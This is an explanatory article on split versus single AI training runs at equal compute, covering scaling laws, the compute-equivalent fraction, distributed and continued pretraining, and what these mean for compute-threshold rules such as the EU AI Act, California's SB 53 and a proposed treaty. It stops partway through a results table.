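# Split versus single training runs at equal total compute

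## What it means to split a training run

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to produce an AI model. Several laws and proposals set a threshold for it, above which extra duties apply or, under one proposed treaty, the training becomes illegal. In a split training run, a developer divides the same total compute into smaller pieces, over time, between sites or among separate models. Whether splitting weakens a compute rule depends largely on how good a model the pieces produce together, compared with the model that one uninterrupted run would have produced with the same compute.

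### How training works

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The output depends on the model's parameters, or weights, which are adjustable numbers. A modern model has billions of them. They start out random, and training adjusts them until the predictions are good.

The training software draws a batch of text, typically a few million tokens, runs the model on it and measures the loss, which is the average prediction error. It then works backwards through the model to compute the gradient, which has one number per parameter showing how fast and in which direction the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly. Finally, it makes an update, moving every parameter a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. A large run repeats this loop hundreds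 of thousands of times or more.

A single update can be divided among many chips because the gradient for a batch is an average over its tokens. A thousand chips can each process a thousandth of the batch and pool their results. The updates themselves must run in order, because each one starts from the weights the previous one produced. Most of the difficulty in splitting a run comes from this dependence.

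Besides the weights, a training run carries over its optimiser state and its learning-rate schedule. The optimiser state usually consists of running averages of past gradients, which the training algorithm uses to steer each step because the gradient from one batch is noisy. The schedule sets the size of the steps, which rises at the start of the run and falls towards the end. The fall matters because small late steps let the model settle, but it also means that a developer who wants to teach the model much more after the schedule ends has to raise the learning rate again.

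Developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights, throughout a run, at the very least so they can recover from hardware failures. The optimiser state is normally included in checkpoints kept for the developer's own use but not in published models.

### Counting the compute

The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. For a standard language model a short formula gives a good estimate of the total:

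C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass takes about 2, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass, which computes the gradient, takes about 4. A model with 70 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

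The formula for total compute does not include time or place, so ten thousand chips working for a few weeks can reach the same total as a hundred chips working for years. This is convenient for a regulator because a developer can calculate the total before training begins, but it does not establish whether the same total always produces the same model.

### Why a run normally sits in one cluster

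Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model trains on batches of 15 million tokens, so the run takes one million updates. Its developer has 10,000 H100s, Nvidia data-centre chips that can each do 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. At a realistic 40% of that speed, the chips need about 1.6 seconds of computing per update and would finish in under three weeks.

After every batch, the chips have to combine their gradients before taking the next step. At two bytes per parameter, the gradient is 140 gigabytes. If half the chips were in another city, connected by a 25-gigabit-per-second line, sending the gradient one way would take 45 seconds. The chips would compute for 1.6 seconds and then wait for 45, so a three-week run would take about a year and a half.

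A second obstacle is the time a signal takes to travel, which more bandwidth doesn't reduce. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a late-2024 essay in the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, explains that models have long been too big for one chip, so developers split up the model as well as the data. The parts of a split model may have to exchange intermediate results many times within one update, and light takes about 20 milliseconds to cross 4,000 kilometres of optical fibre. Developers therefore usually train a model in one building or campus, with extremely fast links between the chips.

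Many organizations want to avoid that arrangement for reasons unrelated to regulation. Hyperdimensional gives the example of a company that can't find ten gigawatts of power in one place but could find two gigawatts in each of five. Universities would like to pool their small clusters, and Chinese developers are limited to the chips that US export controls allow them. Research on splitting would therefore continue even if no compute threshold existed.

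### The rules at stake

Regulators would rather limit what a model can do than how much compute is used to train it, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training, so compute is the available proxy.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP of cumulative compute has capabilities matching those of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Such a model is therefore classed as having "systemic risk", which carries additional duties. This part of the Act has applied since August 2025, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The EU also amended the Act in 2026. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) highlights eight changes, several of which postpone deadlines or strengthen the Commission's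 AI Office. None of the eight changes the 10^25 threshold.

California's threshold is ten times higher. Under its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers of such models must publish a transparency report with each release and report critical safety incidents within 15 days (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Those with revenues above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The threshold may change, because the state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definition. New York and Illinois have frameworks modelled on California's (Ziosi, *Trust but Verify*, 2026). *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading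 AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) adds recommendations for mandatory standards and emergency shutdown powers, but these are not yet law.

The strictest limits are in a proposed treaty that no state has signed. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a ban on all training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need prior approval from inspectors, and existing models could receive no more than 10^23 FLOP of further training. The four lead authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and they envision a coalition led by the United States and China. The 10^24 FLOP ceiling is low by current standards. The 70-billion-parameter example would use about six times that much compute, and by their count between 50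 and 100 models had already passed the ceiling by mid-2025. They concede that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist.

Their draft would also require states to register every connected set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and keep it in a facility open to inspection.

### Limits on the run and limits on the cluster

A FLOP limit caps total compute, while a cluster limit caps how much compute can be used per second. The compute of a run is the speed of the chips multiplied by how long they work.

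Scher and colleagues chose their figures with this in mind. An unregistered cluster of sixteen H100s, running at 8-bit precision and half its rated speed, takes 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where training starts to require approval, and two years to reach 10^24, where it is forbidden. The hardware limit therefore does much to enforce the FLOP limit, provided that each small cluster works alone.

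That proviso is the weak point. In an earlier study, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn that several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each might jointly carry out a large run, so inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres. One site with 5,000 H100s running at 40% of rated speed would need about 19 months to reach 10^26 FLOP, while ten such sites would need about two months if splitting the run between them caused no loss of efficiency.

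The draft treaty addresses this by counting chips in different places as one cluster if they are networked to perform a workload together, or if the connections between their host machines exceed 25 gigabits per second in total. Scher and Thiergart also suggest physically restricting the bandwidth into and out of each group of chips so that it is enough for the text a deployed model sends to its users but not for gradients. How well this limit works depends on how much communication a split run needs.

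Some proposals instead measure compute at each facility. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would have made data-centre operators identify any customer who bought enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill. Hyperdimensional criticizes this requirement because a developer who spreads one run over several facilities may stay below the threshold at each of them. The developer's total would still exceed the threshold, but no single operator would be able to tell.

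### Four ways to split

The most familiar way to divide a run is in time. The developer stops, saves a checkpoint and continues later, perhaps on different chips. Only the checkpoint file passes from one piece to the next. If it contains the weights, the optimiser state and the position in both the schedule and the data, the pause should have almost no effect on training. For the 70-billion-parameter model, this file is roughly 840 gigabytes, which the 25-gigabit line could carry in under five minutes, and it has to be sent only once. Continuing is harder if the file holds only the weights of a finished model, because the developer then has to rebuild the optimiser state and raise the learning rate again on a model that had already settled.

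Training in planned stages is also consecutive, but the developer plans the transitions in advance, so the schedule can account for them from the start. The first stage might use general web text and the second a smaller, better selected dataset. Or the first stage might train a small model, which the developer then enlarges and trains further. Each later stage starts from the previous stage's weights, which are sometimes altered first.

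When a run is split across sites, the pieces run at the same time. Each site, or worker, trains its own copy of the model on its own share of the data, and the sites exchange gradients or accumulated changes to the weights. If they do this at every update, the result is ordinary training with the 45-second wait. If they do it only once in many updates, as in the method called DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), the wait becomes rare, but the copies diverge between exchanges.

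The last way is to train complete models separately and merge them at the end. The models often start from a shared checkpoint but exchange nothing during training. The developer then merges them by averaging their weights or by joining them as components of a larger model.

Splitting a run into consecutive pieces does not make a small cluster faster. Two pieces of 10^24 FLOP, run one after the other on 16 H100s, take four years in total, so the split matters only where a rule counts each piece as a separate run. Simultaneous pieces can also get around a limit on cluster size, because they let many small clusters do the work of a large one. A developer can combine the two methods.

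### Do the pieces add up?

Suppose a rule caps the FLOP of each training run and counts every piece of a split run separately, and a developer trains k pieces, each at the cap. If the pieces combine perfectly, the result is as good as a single run k times the permitted size, so the effective cap is k times the stated one. If combining them gives no benefit, the developer has used k times the compute for a result no better than one piece, which the rule already allowed.

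Real methods presumably fall somewhere in between, and the compute-equivalent fraction measures where. It is the compute a single run would need to match the split run's quality, divided by the compute the split run used. Ten pieces of 10^25 FLOP each, with a fraction of 0.4, match a single run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. A lossless split into three would therefore weaken a fixed compute threshold about as much as one year of that progress.

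A regulator may have reason to worry even if the fraction is low, because the effective size of the run, as a multiple of the limit, is the fraction times k. Ten pieces that are each at the limit and waste 70% of their compute still amount to a single run at three times the limit. That much waste is expensive, which will deter a company that only wants to save money but may not deter a government that wants the model badly enough.

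## Measuring a quality gap in units of compute

Papers on split training usually report two losses, one for the split run and one for a single run with the same compute, rather than a compute-equivalent fraction. The two losses often differ by around one percent. How large that gap is in compute depends on how much more compute a single run needs to lower its loss by one percent, so converting it requires a curve of loss against compute.

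### Scaling laws

Loss in these experiments is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over held-out text. At a loss of 2.33, that probability is typically about 10%. As developers add parameters and data, loss falls smoothly enough for a formula fitted to small runs to predict somewhat larger ones. Researchers call such a formula a scaling law. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) contains an early one, but most later work builds on the form proposed by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

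L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. E is a floor that no model can get below, because a writer could have continued almost any sentence in several ways. The second term is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for limited training. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, the largest with about 16 billion parameters, and fitted these values:

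L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.339 + 410.7/D^0.285

The formula is known as the Chinchilla law, after the 70-billion-parameter model that the team built to test its conclusions.

Their fit turned out to be faulty. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published plot and fitted the same formula again:

L = 1.82 + 482.0/N^0.348 + 2085.4/D^0.366

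The original fitting software stopped before it reached the best values, as the Chinchilla team later confirmed. The original values imply that a developer should use about 70 training tokens per parameter, even though the team used 20 for Chinchilla. The refit implies about 20.

The Chinchilla formula treats model size and data as independent. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that this produces errors of several percent when a model is very large or very small for its data. They couple the two penalties by raising their sum to a further power. On the largest runs they held out from their own experiments, the Chinchilla form was off by 5.2% on average and the coupled form by 0.7%. The coupled form also has a much lower floor, 1.14 instead of 1.75 on the same runs. Videau and colleagues don't claim to have found the true floor. None of their runs is large enough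 for the loss to level off, so they can't distinguish a constant floor from a penalty that shrinks very slowly.

### How loss falls with compute

A developer with a fixed budget C has to divide it between parameters and tokens, subject to C = 6ND. Replacing D with C/(6N) in the Chinchilla law leaves N as the only unknown, and the loss is lowest where its derivative with respect to N is zero. That happens when

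αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Solving for N and D shows that the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the ratio D/N then changes as C^((α−β)/(α+β)). In practice α and β are nearly equal, so the ratio barely changes with compute, and "20 tokens per parameter" is a usable rule at many scales.

With these values in the loss formula, both penalties shrink at the same rate and merge into one term:

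L = E + K/C^γ, where γ = αβ/(α+β)

This is the loss along the compute-optimal line. For the original Chinchilla values, γ is 0.155 and K is about 1,075. For the refit, γ is 0.178 and K is about 2,700.

With exponents this small, loss falls slowly as compute grows. When γ is 0.155, doubling the compute removes only 10% of the loss above the floor. A single run that ends at a loss of 2.33 is 0.64 above the floor. Twice the compute would bring it down to about 2.27, and half the compute would have left it at 2.40. Doubling or halving the compute therefore changes the loss by about 3%, so a split run whose loss is 3% higher than the single run's has wasted about half its compute.

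### The compute-equivalent fraction

If a split run of C in total ends at a loss L_split, a single run of f × C would end there too, where f is the fraction. Let L_single be the loss of a single run that uses the full C. On the compute-optimal line, L_single − E equals K/C^γ and L_split − E equals K/(fC)^γ. Dividing one by the other removes K and C:

f = ((L_single − E)/(L_split − E))^(1/γ)

Research on algorithmic progress uses nearly the same quantity. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) measures an improvement by its "compute-equivalent gain", the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same benefit without the improvement. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines this gain as a function of compute, because some improvements give a larger gain at larger scales. The fraction is the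 compute-equivalent gain from splitting. It is normally below 1 and can also change with scale.

For k equal pieces, the measure has a practical minimum of 1/k, when only one piece is useful. The developer can always keep the best piece and discard the rest, provided that piece makes a sensible model by itself. How bad a given loss gap is therefore depends on k. If a single run using all the compute reaches a loss of 2.33, two pieces reach their minimum at a loss of 2.40, so a 3% gap means that the second piece contributed nothing. Ten pieces reach their minimum at 2.60, and with a 3% gap they still match a single run with about five times the compute of one piece.

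The fraction should never exceed 1, because one cluster could imitate any split run by training the pieces in turn. A result above 1 means that the single run used its compute inefficiently. For example, researchers used to train models until the loss had almost stopped falling. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* estimates that a larger model, stopped earlier, reaches the same loss with 65% less compute. Against a baseline trained in the old way, a split run that trained the larger model and lost nothing to splitting would score about 2.9.

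In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), Charles, Teston and colleagues ran DiLoCo with a single worker, which keeps its second optimiser without splitting the run. This slightly beat ordinary training at every model size, and at 2.4 billion parameters the advantage converts to a fraction of about 1.1. The advantage comes from the second optimiser, which a single run could also use. The choice of baseline also affects published conversions. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) equates going from one DiLoCo worker to eight with a 1.5-fold cut in training compute. That penalty is larger than it would be against ordinary training, because single-worker DiLoCo is a stronger baseline.

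### A gap of one percent

Suppose a single run ends at a loss of 2.33 and a split run with the same compute ends 1% higher, at about 2.353. Charles and colleagues measured a similar gap of 1.1% for eight workers at 2.4 billion parameters.

The simplest scaling law has no floor, so the predicted loss keeps falling toward zero as models grow. Charles and colleagues fitted a law of this kind to their ordinary runs, L = 18.129/N^0.0953, where L is the loss and N is the number of parameters. Every run used 20 tokens per parameter, so compute grows with the square of N, and the exponent in compute is half of 0.0953, or roughly 0.05. Lowering the loss by 1% therefore takes 1.01^(1/0.05) = 1.01^20, or about 1.22, times as much compute.

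With the original Chinchilla floor of 1.69, the single run's loss is 0.637 above the floor and the split run's is 0.660 above it. The ratio is 1.037, and raising it to the power 1/0.155 gives 1.26. A single run could therefore have matched the split run's loss with 1/1.26, or 0.79, of the compute.

The table repeats the calculation for three other fits. One of them, from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), uses the web-text dataset C4, which Charles and colleagues also trained on. The last column shows how much compute a run of 10^26 FLOP would effectively lose to a 1% gap if each law held at that scale.

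| Law | Floor | Exponent in compute | Cost of a 1% gap at loss 2.33 | Fraction | Cost of a 1% gap at 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure power law | none | 0.05 | 1.22× | 0.82 | 1.2× |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.155 | 1.26× | 0.79 | 2.9× |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.178 | 1.28× | 0.78 | 4.4× |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 1.87 | 0.176 | 1.32× | 0.76 | 4.6× |
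| Videau and colleagues, coupled form | 1.14 | 0.105 | 1.20× | 0.83 | 1.5× |

At the scale of the experiments, the choice of law barely matters. All five put the fraction between 0.76 and 0.83.

At 10^26 FLOP, the floor matters a lot. If the scaling law has a high floor, a large run has very little loss left to remove, so 1% of the total loss is a big share of what remains. More remains if the floor is low or zero. Because the data can't determine the floor precisely, nobody can currently say whether closing a 1% gap in a frontier run would take a fifth more compute or several times as much.

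Other work also finds that extrapolating scaling curves is uncertain. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and looked for all the Chinchilla-form curves that fit each set at least as well as the standard procedure's answer. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, the curves' estimates of the compute needed for a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. A fraction is less sensitive to this uncertainty than such a forecast because it compares two nearby points on one curve, but it still depends on the curve's slope there. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) likewise shows that the Chinchilla form describes its own data well but predicts larger runs less accurately as the difference in compute grows. It is safest to quote a fraction with the scale at which it was measured.

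### What a fair comparison needs

Errors in scaling laws are often larger than the gap being measured. A law that is off by 5% can't replace the single run when the difference is 1%, so measuring that difference requires training both the single run and the split one. The law can still convert the measured gap into compute.

Both runs need the same training data and the same test text, because better data lowers the loss without using more compute. They also need the same model size, or the effect of a wrongly sized model could be mistaken for an effect of splitting. Charles and colleagues meet both conditions. With the size fixed, the gap can also be converted to compute through data alone, by calculating how many tokens the single run would have needed to end at the split run's loss. For a 2.4-billion-parameter model with 20 tokens per parameter, the original Chinchilla values then equate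 the 1% gap to a factor of 1.24 in compute instead of 1.26, a negligible difference. The two methods diverge when a model is far from the best balance of size and data.

Comparisons most often go wrong in the tuning. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW, the standard optimiser, with ten alternatives, several of which were reputed to halve the compute needed. When they tuned every optimiser with equal care, the advantage over AdamW never exceeded 1.4 times, and it shrank to 1.1 times for models of 1.2 billion parameters. Much of the remaining reputed advantage had come from comparison with a poorly tuned AdamW baseline. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe halved the compute it needed. In one of their examples, adjusting a few other settings of a small AdamW run lowered its loss from 3.298 to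 3.263, a drop as large as the whole gap in the worked example.

A comparison underestimates the quality lost by splitting if the single run is untuned, and overestimates it if the split run keeps the single run's settings. A regulator should probably worry more about the overestimate, since a developer with a lot of money at stake would tune the split run.

The single run must also have finished its learning-rate schedule. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that a model stopped partway through a long schedule has a higher loss than one whose schedule was planned to end there, and they blame this mismatch for some of the earlier advice to build models too large for their data. Wen and colleagues saw the ranking of optimisers change during the final learning-rate decay, so they compare only finished runs. A checkpoint from the middle of a single run is a convenient baseline for a short split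 run, but it biases the comparison in favour of the split run.

Finally, the total has to include all the FLOP, whether or not they contributed to the final model. If a developer trains eight models and merges the best five, the split run used the compute of eight. The total also includes work that a site repeated after a failure and updates that arrived too late for the other sites to use. Idle time doesn't count, because an idle chip performs no operations. A split run can therefore have a fraction of 1 and still take ten times as long as a single run.

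### From loss to capability

Loss is only a proxy for what a model can do, and how good a proxy it is depends mainly on the training data. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) found that the choice of pretraining data has the largest effect on how a model's training loss relates to its loss on other tasks. With the data fixed, the relation is fairly stable across changes in scale, architecture and training settings, according to the review *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026). *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared several ways of stretching a limited dataset at several model sizes, and all the runs fell on a single curve of benchmark results against loss.

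The main contrary evidence is *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025), a meta-analysis in which benchmark results followed a clean linear trend in only 39% of cases. Small changes in an experiment's set-up could alter the trend completely. This makes it hard to predict a large model's abilities from small ones. The compute-equivalent fraction relies on a weaker assumption, that two models with the same data and the same loss should have about the same abilities, whatever the shape of the trend.

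Benchmarks are also too noisy to measure small gaps directly. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that accuracy on individual tasks varies considerably from one checkpoint to the next, particularly in small models. In Wen and colleagues' tests at 1.2 billion parameters, the optimiser Muon had a 1.1-fold compute advantage over AdamW when measured by loss, but a slightly lower average benchmark score (66.98 against 67.15). A split run that matches a single run on benchmarks may therefore still have lost a tenth or more of its compute.

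After pretraining, developers train a model further, first on examples of good answers (fine-tuning) and then often by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The evidence about these later stages is more mixed. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) trained models on chess through the whole sequence and found that pretraining loss predicted how well they played after reinforcement learning. Consistent with this, in a check on a one-billion-parameter language model, longer pretraining led to better performance and faster improvement per unit of reinforcement learning. If this holds generally, a deficit from splitting would survive later training and might grow. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) also found that stronger base models end up stronger, although it measured strength by the share of problems a model solves at least once in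 several attempts.

In other experiments, lower pretraining loss did not always lead to better performance after fine-tuning. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), models with similar pretraining loss sometimes performed differently after fine-tuning, and in some cases the model with the lower loss did worse. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), models trained without the final fall in learning rate had worse pretraining loss, but after fine-tuning they often performed as well as models trained with it, or better. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026), a study of robot training, cites similar findings, including cases where very long pretraining made a model harder to fine-tune.

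The exceptions mostly involve differences in the training recipe, especially the schedule, and some ways of splitting a run change the recipe. Loss is a good basis for the fraction when workers share one dataset and one schedule. It is a weaker basis when the pieces use different data, or when the developer stops a piece while its learning rate is still high, because the loss may then make the model look worse than it will be after fine-tuning.

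In those cases, the comparison can use benchmark results after identical later training. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* does this by matching pairs of models, and the same method works for split runs. If a split run of 10^23 FLOP clearly outperforms a single run of 6 × 10^22 FLOP, the split run's fraction is at least 0.6.

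## Splitting in time: stopping, resuming and continued pretraining

A developer who splits a run in time may lose none of the compute or more than half of it. The loss depends mainly on what carries over from one piece to the next and on whether the later pieces use the same kind of data.

### Resuming with everything saved

Each update depends only on the current weights, the optimiser state, the next batch and the learning rate. If the checkpoint saves the weights, the optimiser state and the run's position in the data and in the schedule, the first update after a pause has the same inputs it would have had without the pause, so it produces the same weights. The same is true of every later update. The run therefore ends with the same model however long the pause lasts, and the compute-equivalent fraction is 1.

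In practice, resuming a run is slightly less exact. Chips round the result of every addition, so the order of the additions affects the last digits. Resuming on a different number of chips changes that order, and over many updates the tiny differences grow until the weights are visibly different. The effect is like starting from a different random seed. The model changes, but there is no reason to expect it to be worse. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (Liew and Kato, 2025) estimated this kind of random variation by repeating the last part of some runs with new seeds. For models with one billion parameters, the loss varied by about 0.0015. That is equivalent to a change in compute of around 2% in either direction.

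Splitting a run in time adds hardly any repeated work, because the developer can save a checkpoint before a planned pause. If a chip fails without warning, the developer does have to redo every update since the last checkpoint. With one failure a day and a checkpoint every hour, that is half an hour a day on average, or 2% of the compute. But an uninterrupted run on the same chips has the same failures.

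### Keeping the length open

So far the developer has known the total length of training from the start. The usual cosine schedule requires this because the learning rate at every step depends on when the run will end. The rate rises briefly to its peak and then falls along half a cosine wave, typically reaching 10% of the peak at the end of the run. If a developer trains for a planned 300 billion tokens and then finds the compute for 300 billion more, the learning rate has already fallen close to its minimum.

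Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, examined an older alternative in which the learning rate stays constant for most of the run and falls to zero only in a short final phase, the cooldown. Nothing before the cooldown depends on when the run will end, so the developer can stop at any point, save a checkpoint, and decide later whether to cool down or carry on.

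Training at a constant learning rate with a cooldown at the end gives almost the same quality as a cosine schedule. With a 210-million-parameter model, a cooldown over the last 20% of steps matched the best cosine run at several training lengths. On a longer run of about 20 billion tokens, a cooldown over the last 5% nearly matched cosine. At one billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the average benchmark score was 46.26 with cosine and 46.20 or 46.23 with a cooldown, depending on its shape. A short test at eight billion parameters also gave matching losses. Developers have since used the method on very large models, including Kimi K2 from the Chinese developer Moonshot.

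It's surprising that this works, because the loss stays well above that of a cosine run during the constant phase, then drops sharply in the cooldown. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains the drop by picturing the loss as a landscape in which a river runs along the bottom of a steep valley. Progress downstream is lasting improvement, while height above the river is extra loss caused by the noise in each batch's gradient. At a high learning rate, the noise throws the model from one hillside to the other, but the model also moves downstream quickly. When the rate falls, the model settles to the river, and its earlier progress shows up in the loss.

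The picture of the loss as a valley was tested by blending the weights of two checkpoints in varying proportions. Between two checkpoints from the constant phase, the loss first fell and then rose, as it would on a line from one side of a valley to the other. Between two checkpoints from the cooldown, it fell steadily. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically for simpler, bowl-shaped (convex) problems, where the upper bound on the error with a constant learning rate contains a logarithmic term that a cooldown removes.

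*Through the River* (2025) points out that the flat loss of the constant phase makes it hard to judge how good the model will be once the cooldown begins. An inspector who tests a checkpoint saved at a pause will therefore see worse results than the same model would give after a few more days of training.

A developer who wants a finished model after every piece, not just the last, needs more compute. The usual method is to continue the main run at the constant learning rate and branch off a copy for each cooldown. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) note in *Anytime Pretraining* that the next piece restarts from before the cooldown, so the developer has to repeat that stretch of training.

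Suppose training is split into ten equal pieces, each ending with a cooldown that takes up the last 10% of all the training up to that point. The main run uses 9 pieces of compute and the cooldowns use 0.1 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 5.5, for a total of 14.5. The final model is as good as one from a single run of 10, so the fraction is 10/14.5, or 0.69. With 5% cooldowns it is 0.82. If the developer cools down only once, at the end, it is 1.

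### Avoiding the repeated cooldowns

Researchers have tried two ways around this problem. One is to skip the cooldown and average the weights from many recent steps, which cancels much of the noise. Meterez and colleagues trained a 150-million-parameter model for up to 32 times its compute-optimal length and a 300-million-parameter model for up to 16 times. They compared each checkpoint with a separate cosine run tuned for that length.

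These models are very small for the amount of data, so their gaps have to be converted to compute through data alone, with the model size fixed. For a loss gap g after D tokens, the data term of the Chinchilla law gives

f = (1 + g × D^β / B)^(−1/β)

With the original values of B and β, this is a rough guide, since the experiments use other datasets.

Meterez and colleagues chose their settings at four times the compute-optimal length and kept them fixed for longer runs. From that length on, the 150-million-parameter model was at most 0.0051 behind the tuned cosine runs, which is a fraction of 0.94 even if the gap occurred at the greatest length. The 300-million-parameter model beat the tuned cosine runs at every length from four times compute-optimal onward.

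*Anytime Training with Schedule-Free Spectral Optimization* (Apte, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) also replaces the schedule with averaging, using a stronger optimiser but with less complete success. The method matches well-tuned AdamW at 125 and 772 million parameters, but the same kind of optimiser with a cosine schedule planned for the right length is still about 0.03 ahead. The fraction is therefore about 1 against AdamW and roughly 0.7 to 0.9 against the best single run. A developer can avoid most of that shortfall by going back to a constant learning rate and one cooldown.

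The second way is to continue from the cooled-down model. Wen, Li and colleagues argue that the model also makes progress during the cooldown, so there is no reason to discard it. After each cooldown, they returned the learning rate immediately to its constant value and kept training, which produced finished models at 50, 100 and 200 billion tokens in one line of training. At sizes from 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, the results were comparable with separate cosine runs tuned for each length, and better than those of the branching method with the same compute. A fraction near 1 is therefore possible even when every piece ends as a finished model, if the earlier pieces kept a high learning rate until shortly before they ended.

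### Restarting a cosine-trained model

Training for many published models ended with a long cosine decay, and a developer who downloads one usually gets neither the optimiser state nor the original training data. Training such a model further is called continual pretraining.

The missing optimiser state is the smaller problem. *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (Gupta, Thérien and colleagues, 2023) used settings in which the optimiser's two running averages reach back only about 10 and 20 steps. A restarted run rebuilds them almost at once, whereas training on a piece of 300 billion tokens takes over 130,000 steps.

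The learning rate is harder to deal with, because the model learns slowly if the rate stays at its low final value. Gupta and colleagues took a 410-million-parameter model that had finished training on 300 billion tokens of the Pile (a large mixed English dataset) and continued training it on up to 297 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a newer dataset from similar sources. With the rate held at its low final value, the continued model learned SlimPajama best for the first 100 billion tokens, but after 200 billion, a model trained from random weights overtook it.

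Re-warming fixed this. When the team raised the learning rate again and then let it decay, the continued model ended up better on SlimPajama than the one trained from scratch. With a higher peak rate, the model learned the new data better but forgot more of the old. How gradually the rate rose made no lasting difference. Without any warm-up, the loss jumped at first, but the model ended up about as good.

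That comparison is an easy test for a split run. The continued model had twice as much training as the new one, so beating the new model shows only that the first piece of training helped. A fairer test is to compare the continued model with a single run on both datasets.

Re-warming the learning rate raises the loss even when the data doesn't change. Gupta and colleagues found this when they repeated the experiment with the Pile in both pieces. The same group measured the rise in a larger study, *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues, 2024). Returning to the original peak rate raised the loss on the Pile by 0.1 when the model continued on the Pile, and by 0.35 when it continued on SlimPajama. At twice the peak rate, the rises were 0.2 and 0.45.

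Both papers report that on unchanged data the model recovers from the damage slowly or not at all. The evidence that the damage lasts is weak, though. Ibrahim and colleagues show only the first 100 billion tokens of a 300-billion-token schedule, and a cosine schedule is still above three quarters of its peak learning rate at that point. A model always looks worse in the middle of a schedule than it will at the end. The river picture predicts the same rise in loss, since a higher learning rate lifts the model back up the hillside.

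Another of their experiments suggests that the loss mostly recovers. They trained a 405-million-parameter model on three separate 100-billion-token pieces of SlimPajama and wiped the optimiser state between pieces. Repeating the full cosine schedule on each piece worked about as well as two "infinite" schedules, which hold the learning rate constant across pieces and so need no re-warming. Under the infinite schedules, the loss jumped at each boundary because the optimiser state had been wiped, then recovered immediately.

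Wen, Li and colleagues attribute any remaining damage to the cosine schedule. In their runs, raising the learning rate after a short cooldown did not cause the drop in performance that others had seen after a cosine decay, so a sudden increase can't be the whole explanation. They suggest that the cosine schedule's long stretch at low learning rates leaves the model in a state unsuitable for more training.

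### Forgetting and replay

When the second piece uses different data, the model gets worse at predicting the first piece's data, which researchers call forgetting. The usual remedy is replay, which mixes some of the old data into the new. Ibrahim and colleagues kept compute fixed by replacing new tokens with old ones, so a 300-billion-token piece with 5% replay contains 15 billion old tokens and 285 billion new ones.

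Their main experiment is the best available comparison between a split run and a single one. The split models trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, then on 300 billion of SlimPajama with a fresh optimiser and a re-warmed learning rate. The single run trained on all 600 billion tokens mixed together. The table gives the final losses.

| Model | Training | Loss on the Pile | Loss on SlimPajama | Average |
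|---|---|---|---|---|
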